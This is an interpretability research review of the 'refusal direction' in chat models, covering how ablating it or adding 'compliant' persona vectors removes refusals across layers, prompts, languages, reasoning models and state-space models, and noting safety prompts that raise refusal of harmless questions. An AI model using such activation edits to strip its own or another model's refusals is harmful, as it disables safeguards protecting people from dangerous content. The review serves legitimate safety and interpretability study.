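A signal can also fade in later layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that adding a harm vector at layer 10 of a multilingual model increased support for refusal words, but the increase faded within about two layers and was gone by the output at layer 18. Later layers may have cancelled the vector, or the residual stream may have grown until the vector was too small a share of the activation to matter. The harm vector was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal in this model,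 so a refusal vector might have lasted longer.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this more directly on Qwen2.5 7B. On 64 harmful prompts, the refusal metric averaged 4.9. Removing the refusal direction at layer 15 alone lowered it to −4.1, and removing it at every layer lowered it to −12.6. The large drop from ablating one layer suggests that later layers can't produce a sufficient signal independently. But that drop was only about half of the full reduction, so components at other layers probably add to the signal too.

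They then disrupted the 3,000 connections between earlier components that most influenced the projection at layer 15. The metric fell to −9.7, whereas disrupting random sets of connections left it at about 4.6. Restoring only the projection at layer 15, which is one number for each token of the prompt, brought the metric back to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. Nearly all of the effect of these connections on the metric therefore passed through that projection. But they had chosen the connections for their influence on the projection, so other connections could still affect refusal in other ways.

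To tell the explanations apart, researchers could combine two interventions at a layer in the middle of the model. In one, they would set the projection to the harmless average at that layer, for every token, and let the later layers run normally. In the other, they would leave that layer alone and hold each later component's contribution along the direction at its harmless average. The likely results on harmful prompts are:

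| Explanation | Signal removed at the middle layer | Later contributions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| One signal carried forward | Stops refusing | Still refuses |
| Gradual build-up, with every stage needed | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |

The layer-15 result in Qwen2.5 7B is evidence against full redundancy, but it doesn't show whether one signal is carried forward or the signal builds up gradually. Blocking the later contributions in the same model would help show which is happening.

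The test would also have to allow for self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that traces some of this effect to the step that rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. Removing part of an activation shortens it, so rescaling magnifies what is left, including any remaining refusal signal. A model that still refuses after the ablation may have compensated in a way it wouldn't during a normal run. A loss of refusal is easier to interpret, provided that ablating a random direction doesn't also cause it.

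## Does the direction still work when instructions, format, language or reasoning change?

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from short English requests, in models that reply without reasoning first. In practice, a model may also get a long system prompt, a question in another language, or time to reason before it answers. Such a change could break the link between the direction and refusal in two ways. The earlier layers may stop producing activation along the direction, so harmful requests have low projections. Or the later layers may stop responding to that activation, so adding or ablating the direction no longer changes the reply.

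### Safety prompts

A safety prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked whether these prompts help the model recognise harm or make it more inclined to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. Their paper, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, appeared about five months before Arditi and colleagues posted theirs.

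Researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a bridge. They sampled 20 replies to each question from eight chat models with 7 billion parameters, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. They then plotted the activations at the last token along the two main axes of variation. A straight line largely separated harmful questions from harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt didn't noticeably improve the separation, but it moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often.

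With Llama 2's official safety prompt, Orca 2 answered 2% of harmful questions instead of 54%, and refused 4% of harmless ones instead of 0%. Llama 2 already refused every harmful question without the prompt, and adding it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

Zheng and colleagues computed their "refusal direction" by fitting a classifier to the models' refusal rates, not by taking a difference in means. They used activations from the last layer, where a direction may mostly represent the opening words of the reply, and included the activations that the safety prompts had shifted. If safety prompts raise refusal rates, a direction fitted this way will tend to point along the shift they cause, so the match between the two is partly a result of the fitting method.

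Their second experiment is better evidence. They replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable vectors and trained the vectors to move harmful questions along the direction and harmless ones the opposite way. When they started from Llama 2's prompt, compliance with harmful AdvBench requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. The training also rewarded keeping harmful and harmless questions apart, which may account for some of the improvement.

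*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing only the system prompt can substantially raise or lower over-refusal. Instructions affect refusal partly by means other than the projection. Llama 2 models with the refusal direction ablated still refused much of the time under their default system prompt, and undoing the shift that clinician guidance caused in Llama 3.1 8B restored none of its refusals.

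### A compliant persona

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examines another kind of instruction, which tells the model what sort of assistant to be. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for a "compliant" persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and added it at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusals by either adding the refusal direction as well or removing the activation's component along the persona vector.

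| Intervention | Refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal rate, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona vector, and refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona vector, and refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona vector, and refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona vector, then its component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
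| Persona vector, then its component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona vector, then its component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona vector, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The researchers conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but the persona stops later layers from expressing it. Their most striking figure is the return to 96.8% when they removed the persona component at layer 20, but they had just added the vector at that layer, so the removal mainly undid the edit. Removing the component at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, because the vector had not yet entered the residual stream.

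Removing the component at layer 22 restored most of Llama's refusals, so much of the persona vector's effect must occur after that layer. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half, probably because other components had already used the signal.

Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, which the researchers take as a sign that the suppression happens later. But Llama Guard 3 labelled 98% of Llama's replies in that condition unsafe, while a judge that scored harmful information from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01. The model may simply have been writing poor text, and the researchers acknowledge that adding the direction early could cause a separate failure.

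Adding the persona vector could also directly lower the projection onto the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two at layer 20 was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which the researchers consider too small for the persona vector to cancel the refusal signal directly. But the size of the drop also depends on the persona vector's length. At a cosine similarity of −0.18, adding a vector of length 10 lowers the projection by 1.8, which could be most of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts or very little of it. Measuring the projection at layer 22 with the persona vector added would show whether the refusal signal was still there.

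The vector may also have less to do with a persona than its name suggests. Half of the instructions used to compute it asked for full and direct answers, and the other half told the model to withhold information, deflect or refuse. It is therefore close to a vector for complying versus refusing, but derived from instructions instead of harmful requests. Even so, the experiment shows that later layers can respond to the refusal direction while another vector suppresses refusal. Adding the direction at layer 22 brought Qwen back to its normal refusal rate and Llama almost halfway back.

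### Multiple-choice questions

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same questions in two formats. The multiple-choice version is WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The open-ended version removes the answer options and rewords the questions that depended on them. Llama 3.1 8B answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times.

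The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of questions, even those that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. They also picked the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the ones they never refused.

To see whether the refusal signal had changed, Epifantsev and colleagues computed a direction from refused and answered prompts in another collection. They then measured its cosine similarity with the activations at layer 11 of Llama:

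| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, for reference | 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions that Llama mostly refused | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless prompts, for reference | 0.03 |

Among the open-ended questions, the similarity was also higher for those that Llama refused more often. So in this model, the similarity rises with refusal both between formats and within the open-ended format. Its absolute level is less useful, because a cutoff halfway between the harmful and harmless references would be about 0.19, which is above the average similarity even for open-ended questions that Llama mostly refused.

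In Qwen3 8B, the similarities ranked in the same order but were all close to zero. Qwen refused only 67 of the questions analysed, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

Cosine similarity can also fall because the activation's norm grows, even if the projection does not fall. The options and the instruction to pick one might increase the norm, so it would help to see the projections.

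The instruction to reply with a single letter seems to matter more than the answer options. When the prompt contained a question and its options but no instruction about how to answer, Llama gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the token that opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. Adding the instruction lowered this probability to about 0.05. But the instruction also rules out an ordinary refusal, so the first token could change even if the model's tendency to refuse didn't.

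Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, though the correct letter was still far more likely. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Qwen, disabling the top ten heads did not bring back the refusal token.

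Ablating the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge but hardly changed the probabilities of the multiple-choice letters, so the direction doesn't seem to encode the answers. Ablation can't show whether the direction causes refusals in multiple choice if the model doesn't refuse those questions to begin with. A better test would be to add the direction and check whether the model then declines to pick a letter.

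### Other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* translates Arditi and colleagues' prompts from English into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai, Arabic and Yoruba. The paper calls a language "safety-aligned" if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba is the clear exception among the languages tested. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English and 3.5% in German.

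Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% across the safety-aligned languages, whichever language the direction came from. Adding the English direction lowered compliance. In Gemma, compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

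The directions from different languages had high cosine similarities, which would explain why they are interchangeable. As a check in English on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers ablated two difference-in-means vectors that the selection procedure had not chosen. The refusal rate was 100% with one and 55% with the other, compared with 2% for the chosen vector, so the effect depends on which difference-in-means vector is ablated.

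*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar transfer in LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When steering was transferred between English and Chinese, at most 3% of replies contained refusal phrases.

If the direction is much the same in every language, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. The 2025 researchers suggest that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. Their plots partly support this, because the harmful requests that a model answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. But their measure of separation, the silhouette score (higher when two groups are more distinct), doesn't rise and fall with refusal across languages. Llama refused far more in German than in Yoruba, yet its score was lower in German (0.22, compared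 with 0.32 in Yoruba).

They also compared refused and answered harmful requests within each of six languages. Moving activations from the average of the refused requests towards the average of the answered ones made the models comply with between 20% and 100% of the requests they had refused. The reverse shift restored most refusals. This comparison holds harm roughly constant, so it is useful evidence for a signal that tracks refusal. However, some of the groups were very small, and Gemma had answered only about eight of the 572 harmful requests in German.

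#### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in that experiment with few resources for training and testing language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated it on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik:

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance with the English direction added | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
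|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so the later layers can turn the signal into a refusal even in languages where the model almost never refuses by itself. The model seems to fail more at the earlier step of producing that signal from a harmful request. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliant, so some of the measured compliance may be confusion.

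Ablation is harder to assess in these languages because there are few refusals left to remove. Ivanova adjusts for this by measuring how much of the remaining gap an ablation closes:

Δ = (compliance after ablation − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

If compliance rises from 92% to 96%, for example, Δ is 0.5, because half of the refusals have gone. By this measure, ablating the English direction had a large effect in all four languages. Ablating the Belarusian direction also worked well, except in Bashkir, where Δ was only 0.13. Ablating the Bashkir direction in Bashkir itself lowered compliance from 88% to about 72%, a Δ of −1.30.

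Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably work on any language is too strong for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which by the same formula closed about 63% of the gap, and in English it closed about 30%. The Bashkir direction closed only about a quarter of the gap in Belarusian and almost none in English.

If a model treats harmful and harmless requests alike in some language, we would expect a direction computed from that language to be poor, because the difference between the averages contains little about refusal. For such a language, it makes more sense to use the English direction than to compute a new one. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) does this for Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. It reports that English activations alone can restore refusals on four models,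 although the transfer fails for some combinations of model and language.

### Models that reason before replying

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so it is less obvious where to measure the refusal signal. At the end of the instruction, the model has processed the request but has not begun to reason, whereas the activations at the end of the chain of thought can depend on both the request and the reasoning.

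The token position where the projection is measured matters because activations can't depend on later tokens. If a model refuses a request in half of its attempts because it reasons differently each time, the projection at the end of the instruction is identical in all of them. It could at best predict the 50% refusal rate, not which attempts end in refusal.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* generated five thinking texts for each prompt, then five replies from each text. In all four open models tested, replies from the same thinking text varied less in how far they complied than replies to the same prompt overall. In GPT-OSS 20B, the thinking text almost completely determined whether the model refused.

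They also looked at 32 prompts for which refusal depended heavily on the model's reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the thinking text often determined whether the model refused. One opening could lead to consistent refusal, and another with nearly the same meaning to consistent compliance. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The researchers chose these prompts because the outcomes varied, so most requests are probably more predictable from the start.

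Ablation was less reliable in the four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. It increased harmful compliance in all four, but typically also lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. The direction seems harder to separate from general abilities in these models.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the role of the thinking text from that of the activations. They used only the DeepSeek-distilled Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They computed one refusal direction at the end of the instruction and another at the end of the thinking text. They then subtracted a direction from the activations at one layer while controlling which thinking text the model used:

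| Thinking text | Direction subtracted during the reply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | End of instruction | 39% |
| Original | End of thinking | 43% |
| None | End of instruction | 70% |
| Written anew during steering | End of instruction | 94% |
| Written anew during steering | None | 48% |

When the original thinking text was left in place, subtracting either direction reversed fewer than half of the refusals. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the thinking text. If the thinking text has already argued for refusing, the model can attend to that argument at every later token, so changing the activations at one layer may not be enough.

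But when the model could write new thinking text during the intervention, which is closer to how it would normally run, compliance reached 94%. Reusing that new text without any steering gave 48%, so the text alone produced about half of the effect. Reasoning therefore weakens simple steering mainly when researchers hold the old reasoning fixed, and the end-of-instruction direction still has a strong effect if it can influence the reasoning too.

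The 70% without a thinking text is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't give a figure for removing the text without steering, and this model might refuse less when it can't reason. They measured compliance with an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 replies. Phrase matching agreed on only 68% and missed most refusals, so the word lists that work for ordinary chat models may not suit reasoning models.

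Reading the projection at the end of the thinking text should give better predictions, since the activations there can reflect the reasoning. But by then the text may already say that the model will refuse. Researchers would need to compare the projection with a classifier given only the thinking text, and neither of these experiments includes that comparison.

### Models that don't rely on attention

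The refusal direction might also depend on the transformer's design. State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update at every token. Recurrent models such as RWKV-6 are broadly similar, and hybrids such as Zamba2 combine a state-space model with attention.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a probe on the output of each layer's state-space component separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, with an AUROC of 0.99. The prompts had matching sentence structure and wording, and a probe limited to surface features reached only 0.54. Inside the component, the AUROC was 0.95 for the number that controls how strongly each token updates the state, but below 0.80 for the two other quantities the model computes from the token.

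The researchers then tested whether different architectures represent harm in the same way by running the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba and looking for a rotation that aligned the two sets of activations. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it can align them only if the prompts are arranged similarly in both models. After the rotation, a probe trained on Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba's activations. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33.

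The original and rotated probes were both close to perfect, which could hide differences between them, so the researchers left out one category of harm at a time and tested the probes on it. On the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the one from Llama scored 0.75, so the two seem to have the same weaknesses. Probes from Llama also worked in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, where they reached 1.00.

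All of these figures measure harm detection, not refusal prediction. Harm was also readable in five base Mamba models, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99, even though base models don't refuse reliably. The results show that a model can represent harm without attention, but they don't show whether the projection separates refused from answered requests in these architectures.

A direction computed in one model can't be used directly in a model with a different architecture, because the coordinates mean different things. Researchers need to either compute a new direction or rotate the existing one, using a rotation fitted to prompts given to both models. Rotating may work better when there are few labelled examples. With a cutoff that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, a direction rotated from Llama into Falcon-Mamba detected 74.2% of harmful prompts from a category not used to compute it, while a direction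 computed in Falcon-Mamba from the same few labels detected 62.8%.

### Which changes need a new direction

The original direction transfers best between languages where the model refuses reliably. It also keeps much of its effect in languages where the model seldom refuses, and a direction computed from those languages is usually worse. A new language may therefore need a new cutoff for the projection but not a new vector.

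System prompts and personas change how often a model refuses, but they don't clearly change which direction matters for refusal. The English chat direction is a reasonable starting point for both, but its effect can be much weaker than usual, so researchers have to retest it with the instructions in place. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence supports using the direction to detect the low refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B, but doesn't yet show whether adding the direction would restore refusals.

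In a reasoning model, the direction computed at the end of the instruction can still control refusal by changing the reasoning. Predicting whether a particular reply will be a refusal requires a second measurement, using activations from after the reasoning has begun. Only a different model or architecture clearly requires a new direction, or a fitted map from the old one.
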